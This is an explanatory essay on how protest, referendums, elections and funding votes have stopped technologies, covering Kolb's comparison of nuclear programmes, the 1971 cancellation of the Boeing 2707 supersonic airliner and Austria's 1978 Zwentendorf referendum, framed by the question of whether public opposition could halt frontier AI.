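# How public opposition has stopped technologies, and whether it could stop AI

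## What it means for the public to stop a technology

Public opposition stops a technology when protest, votes, lawsuits or consumer pressure lead a government or a company to block or withdraw it in a place where it would otherwise have been used. This is unusual for technologies backed by a government or a large industry, but there are well-documented cases. In 1971 the United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic passenger aircraft, the Boeing 2707, and the programme ended. In 1978 Austrians voted against opening a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. From the late 1990s European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops, and European farmers still plant very few of them. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants, and it shut the last three in April 2023.

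People who want to slow or stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI) cite such cases as precedents. Others answer that these projects were already failing, or that AI is too valuable for the comparison to hold. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Whether the precedents apply to AI depends a good deal on what "stopped" meant in each case and how much the public contributed to it.

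### Halts, reversals and how far they reach

A halt stops a technology before it enters regular use in a country, while a reversal withdraws one already in regular use. The American airliner and the Austrian plant were halts, and Germany's exit from nuclear power was a reversal. Genetically modified crops in Europe were close to a pure halt, because farmers had barely begun to plant them.

Reversals seem to be harder, and the best evidence comes from nuclear power. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, compared 18 industrial democracies up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Kolb calculated what share of its intended reactors each country gave up, whether they were planned, under construction or already running. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where protest began before the country had any nuclear plant, the share was 100 percent. Of the other fourteen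 countries, only Austria reached that figure. The share was 34 percent in Germany and zero in France, Britain, Japan, Canada and Belgium. Kolb attributes the difference to sunk costs, because a government that has already paid for reactors has more to lose by giving them up. That is probably part of the explanation, but the four countries that never started were also small, with more hostile publics and more divided parties than most, so the timing of the protests can't explain the whole difference.

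Nearly all stops are national. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and medical trials that infect volunteers on purpose, attributes this to social norms, which are mostly local. For example, building a reactor is far more acceptable in France than in Italy. Geoengineering is a partial exception, because climate scientists' disapproval has held back research in many countries at once. A national stop can also lead to displacement, where the activity continues elsewhere or imports replace it. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and now buys electricity from France, which generates most of its electricity in nuclear plants.

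A stop can also be temporary. Germany issued no construction licences for nuclear plants between July 1977 and July 1982, although no law forbade them. This was a de facto moratorium, a stop that occurs because officials do not grant approvals. When it ended, the industry started building three more reactors and, after long fights, finished them.

### How opinion reaches a decision

To stop a technology, public opposition has to reach a veto point, which is a decision, such as a vote, permit or budget line, at which one body can stop a project. For example, a family that wants to add a storey to its house needs permission from the town planning office. If the office refuses, the family cannot build, even if the builder and the bank support the project. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of several countries, argues that neither critical opinion nor sizeable protest is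 enough by itself to change nuclear policy. *Democracy's Denominator*, an article on hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, found little or no relationship between what the public wanted and what the government did.

A referendum is the most direct route, because the voters themselves hold the veto. In Italy and Switzerland voters can force a referendum, in some other countries a minority in parliament can, and in many only the government can, or nobody. Where citizens have this power, a government that expects to lose a referendum has a reason to give way before it is held.

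Elections work in a similar way, and again the threat may be enough. In 1976 Denmark's prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, whose party officially favoured nuclear power, saw polls that showed strong opposition. He declared that nuclear energy could come only with broad public support, and the nuclear part of the energy programme stopped. In Spain it took a change of government. The Socialists won the October 1982 election and suspended work on five nuclear plants. Kolb, who traces both cases, adds that voters must care enough about the issue to change their vote over it, and that the parties must disagree about it, because otherwise voters have no one to switch to.

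Opponents can also stop a publicly funded technology by cutting off its money. A legislature has to renew the funding, often every year, and each renewal gives opponents a chance to end the technology without passing a law against it. They need only a majority unwilling to pay for it. The American supersonic airliner ended this way. Opponents can rarely use this route when private investors fund the technology.

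Permits give opponents a different advantage because officials can stop a project by doing nothing. According to AI Impacts, regulators have an incentive to do so because they take the blame when something they approved goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and rarely answer for refusing something good. Courts can add to the opponents' advantage. In 1976 the German parliament required nuclear plants to take every necessary precaution in the light of current science and technology, a phrase vague enough to leave much of the licensing question to judges. The next year courts suspended construction at four sites. At one of them, Brokdorf, the judges asked how they were supposed to identify the public interest when politicians contradicted one another about it. Lawsuits mostly caused delay, and in the end they defeated only one German plant, Mülheim-Kärlich.

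A consumer boycott bypasses the state and puts pressure on a company, which can then stop the project itself. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. The environmental group Greenpeace called for a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's filling stations, especially in Germany, and within weeks the company dropped the plan. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998), a review of research on what protest movements achieve, notes that this seems a clear success, but that nobody can rule out in advance that someone else, such as a politician, changed Shell's mind.

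Few movements reach a veto point without elite allies, such as parties, ministers, legislators or prominent scientists who take up their cause inside institutions. Parents who want a crossing outside a school, for example, gain an ally when a councillor puts their petition on the agenda. In Kolb's 18 countries, conflict among the political parties correlated with abandoned reactors more strongly than any other factor, at 0.63 on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. The correlation for movement strength was only 0.34, which could be due to chance with so few countries. France had one of the strongest anti-nuclear movements, but its parties largely agreed with each other, and the movement changed nothing in the national programme. Kolb scored party conflict and movement strength by personal judgment from earlier histories, so the order of the correlations is more reliable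 than the exact figures.

Timing often depends on a trigger event, a widely reported event that quickly turns attention or opinion against a technology, whether or not the event caused harm. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of deliberate-infection trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts is unsure whether such events changed the course of the technologies or are simply the most memorable examples for people who already opposed them.

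### Why cause is hard to establish

Researchers broadly agree that protest movements have effects, but they agree much less on how to measure them, as Giugni and Bosi observe in *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment*. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the opposition. If a project had a 50 percent chance of collapsing by itself and protest raised that to 70 percent, the effect of the protest was 20 percentage points, even if the project did collapse. If the project would have run out of customers two years later anyway, the opposition brought its end forward by two years, which may or may not matter much.

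Nobody can observe what would have happened without the protest. One way to estimate its effect is to compare what a country built with an old forecast of what it meant to build. The political scientist Wolfgang Rüdig did this for nuclear power with a forecast from the early 1970s and found that Switzerland had built 48 percent less than planned. When Kolb repeated the calculation with a forecast from 1977, Switzerland came out 19 percent above the forecast. The Swiss reactors were the same in both calculations, but by 1977 the forecasters had already allowed for the success they expected the protesters to have, so the second comparison left that effect out.

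When a project that was already failing is abandoned, it can look as if protest stopped it. Some scholars say this about the American reactors that utilities abandoned half-built, because costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Kolb agrees that the reactors had become uneconomic but argues that protesters helped make them so. Lawsuits and site occupations lengthened construction, which raised costs and left more time for the demand forecasts to go wrong. A German estimate from 1981 put the cost of nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 if court orders and changed safety requirements had not delayed the plants. Protesters weren't responsible for all of that difference, since regulators would surely have tightened some of the rules without them. Still, the objection that a project was uneconomic is weaker than it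 sounds, because one also has to ask when and why it became uneconomic.

When a company withdraws an AI product after a protest, the protest is only one of several possible reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews some 160 sources on why organisations decide against building an AI system or abandon one, and examines real cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. It sorts the reasons into six groups. One of them, stakeholder feedback, covers resistance from employees, users and activists. The others include lack of money or skills, technical problems, legal risk and changed priorities within the organisation. In the real cases, the reasons were often not ethical ones.

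A technology can be very valuable to society even if no single company or government can collect that value. Replacing coal with nuclear power, for example, would spare many people ill health, but the plant's owner cannot charge them for that benefit. A company or government that rejects such a technology gives up much less than its total value, so the rejection is weaker evidence that the public can overcome a strong incentive. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason to doubt its own examples.

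### The bias in famous cases

Anyone who studies only successful opposition will find features that the successes share, but some of those features will not have contributed to the success. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economics. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth in poorer countries tended to study Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept labour unions weak, and a number of scholars concluded that weak unions help growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on labour repression and found that it accounted for only about 7 percent of the differences in growth, with growth slightly slower where repression was greater. Slow-growing countries had repressed their unions just as often, but few scholars had studied them.

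Research on nuclear protest has had the same problem. Most comparisons drew on some or all of the same four countries (France, Germany, Sweden and the United States), and the usual conclusion was that movements win where political institutions are open, with strong courts, federal states and other points of access. Across all 18 of Kolb's countries, that relationship is close to zero, at 0.11 on the scale above. Without the four countries that never built a reactor, it rises to 0.51. Open institutions seem to help where a movement has to obstruct a programme already under way, and to matter much less where the government has not yet started one. Avoiding this kind of error requires looking at places where people opposed the same technology and it survived.

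A second bias has the opposite effect. Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people forget the technologies that nobody built, or decide afterwards that they could never have worked. The essay lists dozens of delayed or abandoned technologies, including a Soviet computer network, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or begun. Some entries are doubtful. For example, the essay explains the decline of the early electric car by a preference for the more masculine petrol engine, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. Maas attributes only a few of the decisions to public pressure, treaty commitments or real worry about risk, and the others to cost, bureaucratic infighting or political upheaval. The forgotten cases therefore suggest that stopping a technology is more common than it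 looks, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the public stops one.

We need to answer three questions about each case. Which decision stopped the technology, and who had the power to make it? What else was working against the technology at the time, such as rising costs, weak demand or a rival technology? How long did the stop last, both in that country and anywhere the work could move to?

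## The American supersonic airliner, cancelled in 1971

Congress stopped funding the Boeing 2707, a supersonic transport (SST), in March 1971. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it over eight years, and no aircraft had flown. Congress had easily approved funding for the SST as late as 1969. Opponents won within about a year and a half of that vote, although officials had known about most of the plane's problems since 1963.

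### Kennedy's commitment

President John F. Kennedy announced the programme in June 1963. Britain and France had agreed to build a supersonic airliner together, the Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had just taken options on six. American manufacturers dominated the market for long-distance jets, and officials feared that losing the next generation of aircraft would hurt the country's prestige, its balance of payments and one of its strongest industries. Private companies would build the American supersonic transport (SST), and the federal government would pay most of the development costs. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, points out that military research had often helped civil aviation, but the government had never before sponsored and directed a civilian aircraft itself.

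The economic case was weak from the start. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found no economic justification for an SST programme. Even the manufacturers bidding for the contract could make only a marginal case that the plane could compete with large ordinary jets. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Supersonic Transport*, a detailed account that sides with the plane's critics, suggest that officials understood this and went ahead because they saw no way out of the international race. Kennedy told Congress that insurmountable technical problems, poor economics, or overly disturbing sonic booms might justify redirecting or ending the project. Primack and von Hippel judge that all three had occurred by 1969.

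### Sonic booms and the Oklahoma City tests

Any aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which are almost instantaneous jumps in air pressure. On the way to the ground they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people below hear a sonic boom, a crack or bang like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for the whole supersonic part of the flight, although many people think it happens only once, when the aircraft passes the speed of sound. It moves along the ground much as a motor boat's wave runs along a river bank, and it covers a strip tens of miles wide. An SST flying supersonically from New York to Los Angeles would have disturbed nearly everybody who lived under its route.

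Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure is about 2,100 psf, so a boom of 2 psf raises it by only a tenth of a percent, but the rise is so abrupt that it is very loud. According to Kennedy's proposal, the public would accept booms of 1 psf, booms of 1.5 psf would bring scattered reactions, and booms of 2.5 psf would be comparable to thunder or an explosion at close range.

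In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, now the Federal Aviation Administration), which ran the programme, tested sonic booms on Oklahoma City. From February to July a jet fighter produced eight booms a day over the city, roughly 1,200 in all, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. According to Slate's *Boom and Bust* (2014), the agency chose a city that depended on aviation, which should have made its residents more patient than most, yet 655 complaints arrived in the first week. Time's *Aviation Boom Town*, published during the tests, mentions complaints from a woman who thought her furniture was shrinking and a farmer whose hens had lost interest in laying. By the end more than 15,000 people had complained, and almost 5,000 had claimed damages for broken glass and plaster. The Air Force paid only 6 percent of the claims, and payments and awards came to $218,000.

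The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times during the test. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reported that the booms interfered with ordinary life and annoyed people. At the end, 73 percent thought they could learn to live with the booms and 27 percent thought they could not. The FAA stayed optimistic, and in 1968 the programme's director still believed people would come to accept the boom, as they had accepted other unpleasant side effects of transport. But 73 percent is a poor result for a noise that nobody under the route can avoid, even though it would be a good one for a product people can choose to buy. In a city of 300,000, the other 27 percent would be about 80,000 people.

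Other cities reacted in much the same way, so there is no sign that Oklahoma City's residents were unusually sensitive to sonic booms. A Gizmodo article on the tests reports about 5,000 complaints after 150 supersonic flights over St. Louis in 1961 and 1962, and 7,116 after only 49 flights over Chicago in 1965. Chicago produced more than ten times as many complaints per flight as Oklahoma City, but its population was also more than ten times as large.

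### The plane grows heavier and louder

Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with a swing wing, which pivoted outward for take-off and landing and backward for supersonic flight. The FAA hoped this would allow a moderately sized aircraft with a tolerable sonic boom. After more than a year of work, Boeing admitted that the machinery to hold and move the wing was too heavy, and in 1968 it went back to a fixed wing. The FAA could have accepted a less economical plane of the original size or cancelled the project, but it chose a larger plane with a stronger boom.

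| | Kennedy's proposal, 1963 | Boeing's design after the swing wing failed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom while cruising | under 1.5 psf | 2 psf |
| Boom while accelerating | under 2 psf | 3.5 psf |
| Engine noise | no louder than existing jets | far louder than any existing jet |

The cruising boom was now about 50 percent stronger than the average boom over Oklahoma City. The 27 percent of people there who could not live with the weaker boom is therefore probably a low estimate of how many would have objected to the airliner's. The FAA had also chosen a General Electric engine over a much quieter one from Pratt and Whitney, while the designers were trying to save every pound of weight. An unnamed official had already told the New York Times in October 1966, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

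### From one Swedish engineer to a national campaign

Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle*, a study based on archives and interviews with activists, divides the opposition into three phases. Until 1966 it was largely the work of Bo Lundberg, the head of Sweden's Aeronautical Research Institute. Lundberg had written and spoken against supersonic airliners since 1960, and he worked out many of the technical arguments that later opponents used. But nobody had yet seriously tried to take those arguments to the American public.

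William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, decided to try after reading one of Lundberg's articles. In March 1967 he and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which began the second phase. Shurcliff ran the league from home in the evenings and at weekends, and addressed its newsletters with a machine he had built from scrap wood, rubber bands and a bicycle handlebar grip. The league had only about 4,000 members, but Shurcliff's press releases were accurate and well written, and in 1967 and 1968 they appeared in an average of five newspapers a day. Many papers also printed his maps of "bang zones", where the booms would be heard. His handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies, and he posted another 10,000 to congressmen, airline officials and others. Two advertisements in the New York Times cost $7,000 and brought in, among other replies,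 an anonymous gift of $10,000. The league later supplied most of the money for the whole American campaign.

The third phase began in early 1970 with the Coalition Against the SST, which brought the environmental groups together to lobby Congress. Its organiser was Laurence Moss, a young engineer who had lost faith in the SST while working at the Department of Transportation. A wealthy schoolteacher who wanted to pay for a campaign had approached Senator Edmund Muskie's staff, who put the teacher in touch with Moss.

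Moss and his allies were good at turning figures into things a senator could picture. Moss testified that the SST would be as disturbing from 15 miles away as an ordinary jet from one mile. The Federation of American Scientists sent every senator maps of the cities the engine noise would reach. When the Department of Transportation gave each congressman a map of the contracts his state could expect, the economist George Eads drew his own, showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back. The coalition also persuaded fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to publish statements against the project.

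The most quoted comparison came from the physicist Richard Garwin, who told Congress that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets. The SST's engines would have been 17 decibels noisier than the standard for ordinary jets, which is 50 times the sound energy but only about three times as loud to the human ear.

### The reports that Nixon held back

After Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, he ordered two reviews of the SST. Garwin led one, by a panel of outside experts, which recommended that the government end its support. The other, by a committee of senior officials, was nearly as unfavourable. Its economists doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets, and its panel on trade concluded that the Concorde, the reason for starting the programme, was in commercial trouble. Its panel on the human environment found that a very high percentage of the people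 affected would consider the sonic booms intolerable.

In September 1969 Nixon went ahead anyway, because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. His administration tried to keep both reports confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin got the committee's report released that autumn, but Garwin's stayed secret until long after the SST was cancelled. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, had advised against subsidising the plane in March 1969. A year later he supported it, explaining to a congressman that he was a soldier and the president had made up his mind. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, the SST's most persistent opponent in Congress, wrote to the other members of the committee to ask whether they had changed their views too, and none had done so substantially. Primack and von Hippel think Congress might have cancelled the SST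 between 1964 and 1968 if the public had been able to hear competent critics.

Nixon made one concession when he promised that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. But in August 1970 he told a group of schoolchildren that by 1980 they would be able to fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half, which would require supersonic flight over the country.

The committee's report changed almost nothing at first. Late in 1969 Congress approved funding for the plane by about the same margin as in 1966 and 1967. Two senators from Boeing's home state of Washington, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars of spending, so they could reward or punish colleagues for their votes. Only 19 senators had opposed the SST in 1967, and Magnuson boasted that he could have persuaded half of them if he had needed to. Official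 criticism of the plane was now public, but senators risked very little by ignoring it because most voters had not yet taken an interest.

### Ozone and skin cancer

In May 1970 the opponents gained a new argument and an ally inside the administration. Russell Train, who had served on Nixon's review committee and now chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, told Proxmire's committee in Congress that SSTs might damage the atmosphere. The planes would fly at 60,000 to 70,000 feet, in the stratosphere, where the air mixes so little vertically that exhaust can stay for years. Train warned that 500 SSTs and Concordes could increase the water in that layer by 50 to 100 percent. The extra water might warm the climate and destroy some of the ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. He wanted scientists to understand these effects before any country flew such planes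 in large numbers. According to one of Proxmire's aides, people had dismissed the idea as a scare story until Train took it up.

The claims soon became more alarming. Kurlander's article on the SST's history describes two. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a House hearing that the loss of ozone could cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year. Many reputable scientists supported the estimate, but some congressmen held McDonald's study of UFOs against him. In May Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, argued that the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust could destroy far more ozone. He warned that a fleet of 500 might blind animals that lived outdoors. The programme's director, William Magruder, called the critics "Chicken Littles".

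Later research supported some of the critics' claims. Primack and von Hippel report that by 1974 nitrogen oxides looked much more dangerous than they had in 1969, and water vapour perhaps less so. Train had been right to worry, though he had worried mostly about water vapour. The basic chemistry is now well established, and Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry partly for showing how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. The amount of damage was much harder to predict, and scientists kept arguing about it after the SST was cancelled. Nobody could test the predictions directly, because no fleet of close to 500 supersonic airliners ever flew.

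The ozone dispute probably lost the SST some votes, but it can explain only part of the cancellation. The Senate had already voted against funding the plane three months before McDonald gave his figure for skin cancer, and Johnston's warning came after both chambers had ended the funding.

### The votes

The SST regularly needed new money from Congress, and its opponents used these votes to try to block it. In May 1970 the House of Representatives approved the funding by only 176 votes to 172. Support had fallen without any accident, after the first Earth Day, on 22 April, made the environment a major national issue. At Boston's airport, police arrested twelve people who had climbed into coffins to protest against the SST's noise and pollution. It was also an election year, and in many states environmentalists made the SST a campaign issue, so senators who had voted for it had to defend their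 votes.

On 3 December 1970 the Senate rejected the funding by 52 to 41, although Magnuson and Jackson had called in every favour they could. One of Magnuson's aides said afterwards that trading votes and pressuring colleagues worked on small issues, but not when the whole country was watching.

The two chambers then agreed to pay for the SST until the end of March 1971 and to hold a separate vote on it before the money ran out. The House voted against the plane by 215 to 204, and on 24 March the Senate did the same by 51 to 46.

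The administration tried once more in May. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader and later president, persuaded the House to restore some of the money. The Senate refused on 19 May by 58 votes to 37, according to *S.S.T. Vote* (1971), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The majority against the SST had grown from 5 votes to 21 in eight weeks. The Senate then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in the SST.

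### Why Congress changed its mind

In the early 1970s Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, especially those who had changed sides, and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental arguments would have been enough alone. This kind of evidence has a weakness, since few politicians will say that they simply followed public opinion. But the vote counts also support his conclusion. In March 1971 the SST would have survived if six members of the House and three senators had voted the other way, and with margins that small, several causes could each have been necessary.

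Suisman believes that the sonic boom was the key to the victory. The boom certainly created the movement, and no other objection reached so many people so early. But by 1970 Nixon had promised that the SST would not fly supersonically over land, so a senator who trusted him could vote for the plane without expecting booms at home. The promise also hurt the plane's commercial prospects, because an airliner that has to slow down over land is worth less to an airline, and many of the FAA's own market forecasts assumed that it would not have to. So opposition to the noise also weakened the business case, much as Kolb argues that protest weakened it for American reactors.

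The business case had never been strong. Airlines had ordered 122 of the planes, according to HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington state history. But the SST would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747, with a shorter range and almost no room for cargo. This is a good reason to doubt that the SST would ever have made money, but it can't explain why it was cancelled in 1971. The government had known about the poor prospects for eight years and funded the plane anyway, and Britain and France finished the Concorde despite similar doubts.

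Primack and von Hippel think that spending priorities finally decided most of the votes. The economy was weak, the budget was tight, and the SST needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. On Earth Day, Senator Walter Mondale compared the $290 million that the SST was due to receive in 1971 with the $200 million a year the government spent feeding hungry children. It was hard to ask taxpayers to pay for a faster trip that few of them would ever take. The weak economy could also have saved the plane, since about 13,000 aircraft workers stood to lose their jobs. The administration relied more and more on that argument, but many observers concluded that the SST had become an expensive form of welfare for the industry.

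The environmental movement probably ended the SST several years early and saved the public a good deal of money. Its campaign turned a routine budget item into a national issue, and once voters were paying attention, the cost and doubtful economics counted for much more. Without the campaign, Congress would very likely have kept funding the project in 1971, as it had in 1969, and Boeing would have built its two prototypes. It is much less likely that airlines would then have bought enough of the planes to make production worthwhile, so the campaign probably did not prevent the SST from becoming common.

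### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The opponents' other success, which has lasted much longer, was the FAA's 1973 ban on civil aircraft flying faster than sound over the United States, with exceptions for authorised flights such as tests. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the ban to the public backlash against the test flights of the 1960s and 1970s. Primack and von Hippel think Shurcliff deserves more credit for the ban than anyone else.

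The government now wants to repeal the ban. On 6 June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to do so within 180 days. The agency missed that deadline and published only a proposal, in July 2026. The public had until 17 August to comment, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA also plans a second rule, on noise at take-off and landing, and aims to finish both in mid-2027, according to its *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight*. The ban stays in force until a final rule replaces it. Congress may also force the FAA to repeal the ban. The House passed a bill on 24 March 2026 that would require repeal within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar one on 22 July.

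The proposed rule would replace the limit on speed with a limit on noise. An airliner could fly faster than sound over land if its boom stayed below 0.11 psf at the ground, about a twelfth of the average over Oklahoma City. One way to do this is to fly only slightly faster than sound, at the right height and in the right weather. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so the shock waves bend back upward before reaching it, and people below hear at most a low rumble. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025.

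Environmental groups and noise campaigners have already signalled that they will oppose the change, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*. But the proposal would keep most of what the opponents of the 1960s wanted. The Boeing 2707 still could not legally fly at supersonic speed over land, because its cruising boom would be about 18 times the proposed limit.

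## Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant and the 1978 referendum

In November 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against starting up the nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. The plant was complete and its fuel was on site, whereas the American SST had never flown when Congress cancelled it. The reactor never ran, and Austria never built another nuclear power plant. For more than six years after the vote, leading politicians looked for a way to reverse it. The near-universal opposition to nuclear power that Austria is now known for developed later.

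### A plant with powerful supporters

In 1968, when the conservative People's Party was in government, Austria decided to build a nuclear plant. Work began under the Socialist government of Bruno Kreisky, who became chancellor in 1970. The German company Kraftwerk Union built a boiling water reactor of about 700 megawatts. According to Nuclear Heritage Network's *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria*, the plant was to supply about 10 percent of the country's electricity, and official plans in 1975 called for three such plants by 1985. Construction cost about 8 billion schillings, or €580 million at the rate used when Austria later adopted the euro.

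The trade unions, the industry federation and the chamber of commerce all supported the plant, expecting nuclear power to bring cheap electricity, growth and jobs. These groups had unusual influence in Austria, where organised labour and business settled much of economic policy with the government and the two large parties. The electricity companies had been less eager at first, because Austria had cheap hydropower and room to build more of it. The public did not object much. *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer's study of how Austria came to reject nuclear power, reports that in the early 1970s more than half the people in the region supported the plant and over 30 percent were indifferent.

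### From local protests to a national movement

Opposition to Zwentendorf started small, with about 200 people joining a protest trip to the site in 1970. In 1972 an opponent named Walter Soyka came to the construction hearing with powers of attorney from more than 900 people, and the state police removed him. Most of the early opponents were conservatives or nature lovers who considered themselves unpolitical.

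Austria's first mass protest against nuclear power opposed a reactor that Switzerland planned at Rüthi, a few kilometres from Feldkirch in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state. Between 1973 and 1975 opposition spread through Vorarlberg with strong support from its main newspaper, the Vorarlberger Nachrichten, and about 20,000 people came to the largest demonstration. The Austrian government felt obliged to oppose the Swiss reactor while it was building its own. In the same years, opponents near Linz kept arguing against Austria's second planned plant, at St. Pantaleon, until its backers postponed it and then abandoned it.

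Left-wing groups joined the opposition in 1975, encouraged by the occupation of a reactor site at Wyhl in West Germany. Opponents set up groups in most of the large state capitals and linked them in a national organisation, the Initiative of Austrian Nuclear Power Opponents. In 1976 a group of mothers from Vorarlberg held a hunger strike outside the chancellor's office in Vienna, according to the history on the plant's website, NPP Zwentendorf.

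The government then helped the movement by accident. It assumed that people were sceptical because they knew too little, so from autumn 1976 it held public debates around the country, where experts would explain the arguments for and against. Opponents filled the halls, and the national media reported on ordinary citizens, some young women, loudly contradicting eminent scientists. The debates gave opponents an audience and a reason to organise in each city, and made it look as if politicians and experts had taken the decision against the public's wishes. In October 1977 Kreisky refused to talk to demonstrators outside his office and called them rascals. A communist group uncovered plans to deliver the reactor fuel secretly in January 1978, so the fuel had to be flown in by helicopter.

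### The People's Party changes sides

The People's Party withdrew its support in 1977, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, an audio guide from the House of Austrian History, a museum in Vienna. Its motives were largely electoral. Sweden's centre-right opposition had won the 1976 election after making nuclear power a central issue, and the People's Party hoped to return to government the same way. But its business wing still wanted the plant. The party's chairman, Josef Taus, found a position both sides could accept. The party supported nuclear power in principle, but safety came first, and questions about it were still open. In the summer of 1978 he broke off talks with Kreisky. The small Freedom Party also opposed the plant.

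Bayer concludes that the movement put nuclear power on the political agenda, but that rivalry between the parties ended the consensus in favor of it. This probably gives the movement too little credit. A party can win votes by opposing a power plant only if many voters already dislike it, and in the early 1970s few did.

### Why Kreisky called the vote

The Socialists had a majority of three seats in parliament and could have approved the plant alone. But the government had first said it would start Zwentendorf only if all three parties agreed, and later only if the People's Party did. If it went ahead alone, the Socialists would bear sole responsibility for a project that both large parties had wanted, with an election due the next year. Kreisky tried to win over individual People's Party deputies and failed, according to hdgö's *1974–1978*, the museum's page on the protests.

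A referendum offered a way out. Anti-nuclear activists and the Socialist youth organisation had already suggested one, and the industry federation had taken up the idea. Kreisky had always rejected it, but in June 1978 he agreed. He expected to win because polls showed a clear majority for the plant. In July, parliament passed a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy that would take effect only if voters approved it. The vote was the first national referendum since Austria had introduced them.

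As the vote approached, the polls got worse for the plant. Kreisky wrote in his memoirs that Socialist voters were not motivated to turn out, so he put his own reputation behind the plant. When journalists asked whether he would resign if he lost, he answered, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign." He was one of the most popular politicians in the country, so the hint was likely to bring out Socialists who cared little about reactors. But it also gave his opponents a reason to vote no. According to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the Salzburg anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the strongest argument for a yes vote was that the country could not waste all the money it had spent on the plant.

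### The result

On the evening of 5 November the interior minister, Erwin Lanc, announced that voters had rejected the plant by 50.47 to 49.53 percent. The final official count was 1,606,777 votes against and 1,576,709 for, a majority of 30,068. The plant would have won if 15,035 people, about one voter in 212, had voted yes instead of no, or if one in sixty of the 1.8 million people who stayed at home had voted yes. Turnout was 64.1 percent, and the 75,996 invalid ballots were two and a half times the margin.

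The states voted very differently.

| State | Turnout (%) | Against the plant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 75.8 | 84.4 |
| Tyrol | 44.5 | 65.8 |
| Salzburg | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Upper Austria | 68.0 | 52.8 |
| Lower Austria | 71.8 | 49.1 |
| Styria | 58.0 | 47.2 |
| Carinthia | 63.0 | 45.9 |
| Vienna | 63.7 | 44.6 |
| Burgenland | 68.0 | 40.2 |
| Austria | 64.1 | 50.5 |

Vorarlberg had only about 3 percent of Austria's voters, but without it Austria would have voted yes by about 57,000 votes. Its majority against the plant was 87,317 votes, larger than the majority in favor in Vienna, which had seven times as many voters. The state had both the highest turnout and the highest share of no votes, most likely because of the campaign against the Swiss reactor a few years earlier.

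Elsewhere, industrial areas tended to vote yes and farming areas no, and support generally rose with distance from nuclear plants, Austrian or foreign. The village of Zwentendorf was an exception and voted for its plant by 1,023 to 821. Opponents attributed this to the money that construction had brought in. In Tulln, the nearest sizeable town, 63 percent voted no.

### Nuclear power or Kreisky?

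Many Austrians came to believe that Kreisky had caused his own defeat. They thought conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power had voted no because they wanted him to resign. Supporters of the plant liked this explanation because it implied that a second vote, on nuclear power alone, would go their way.

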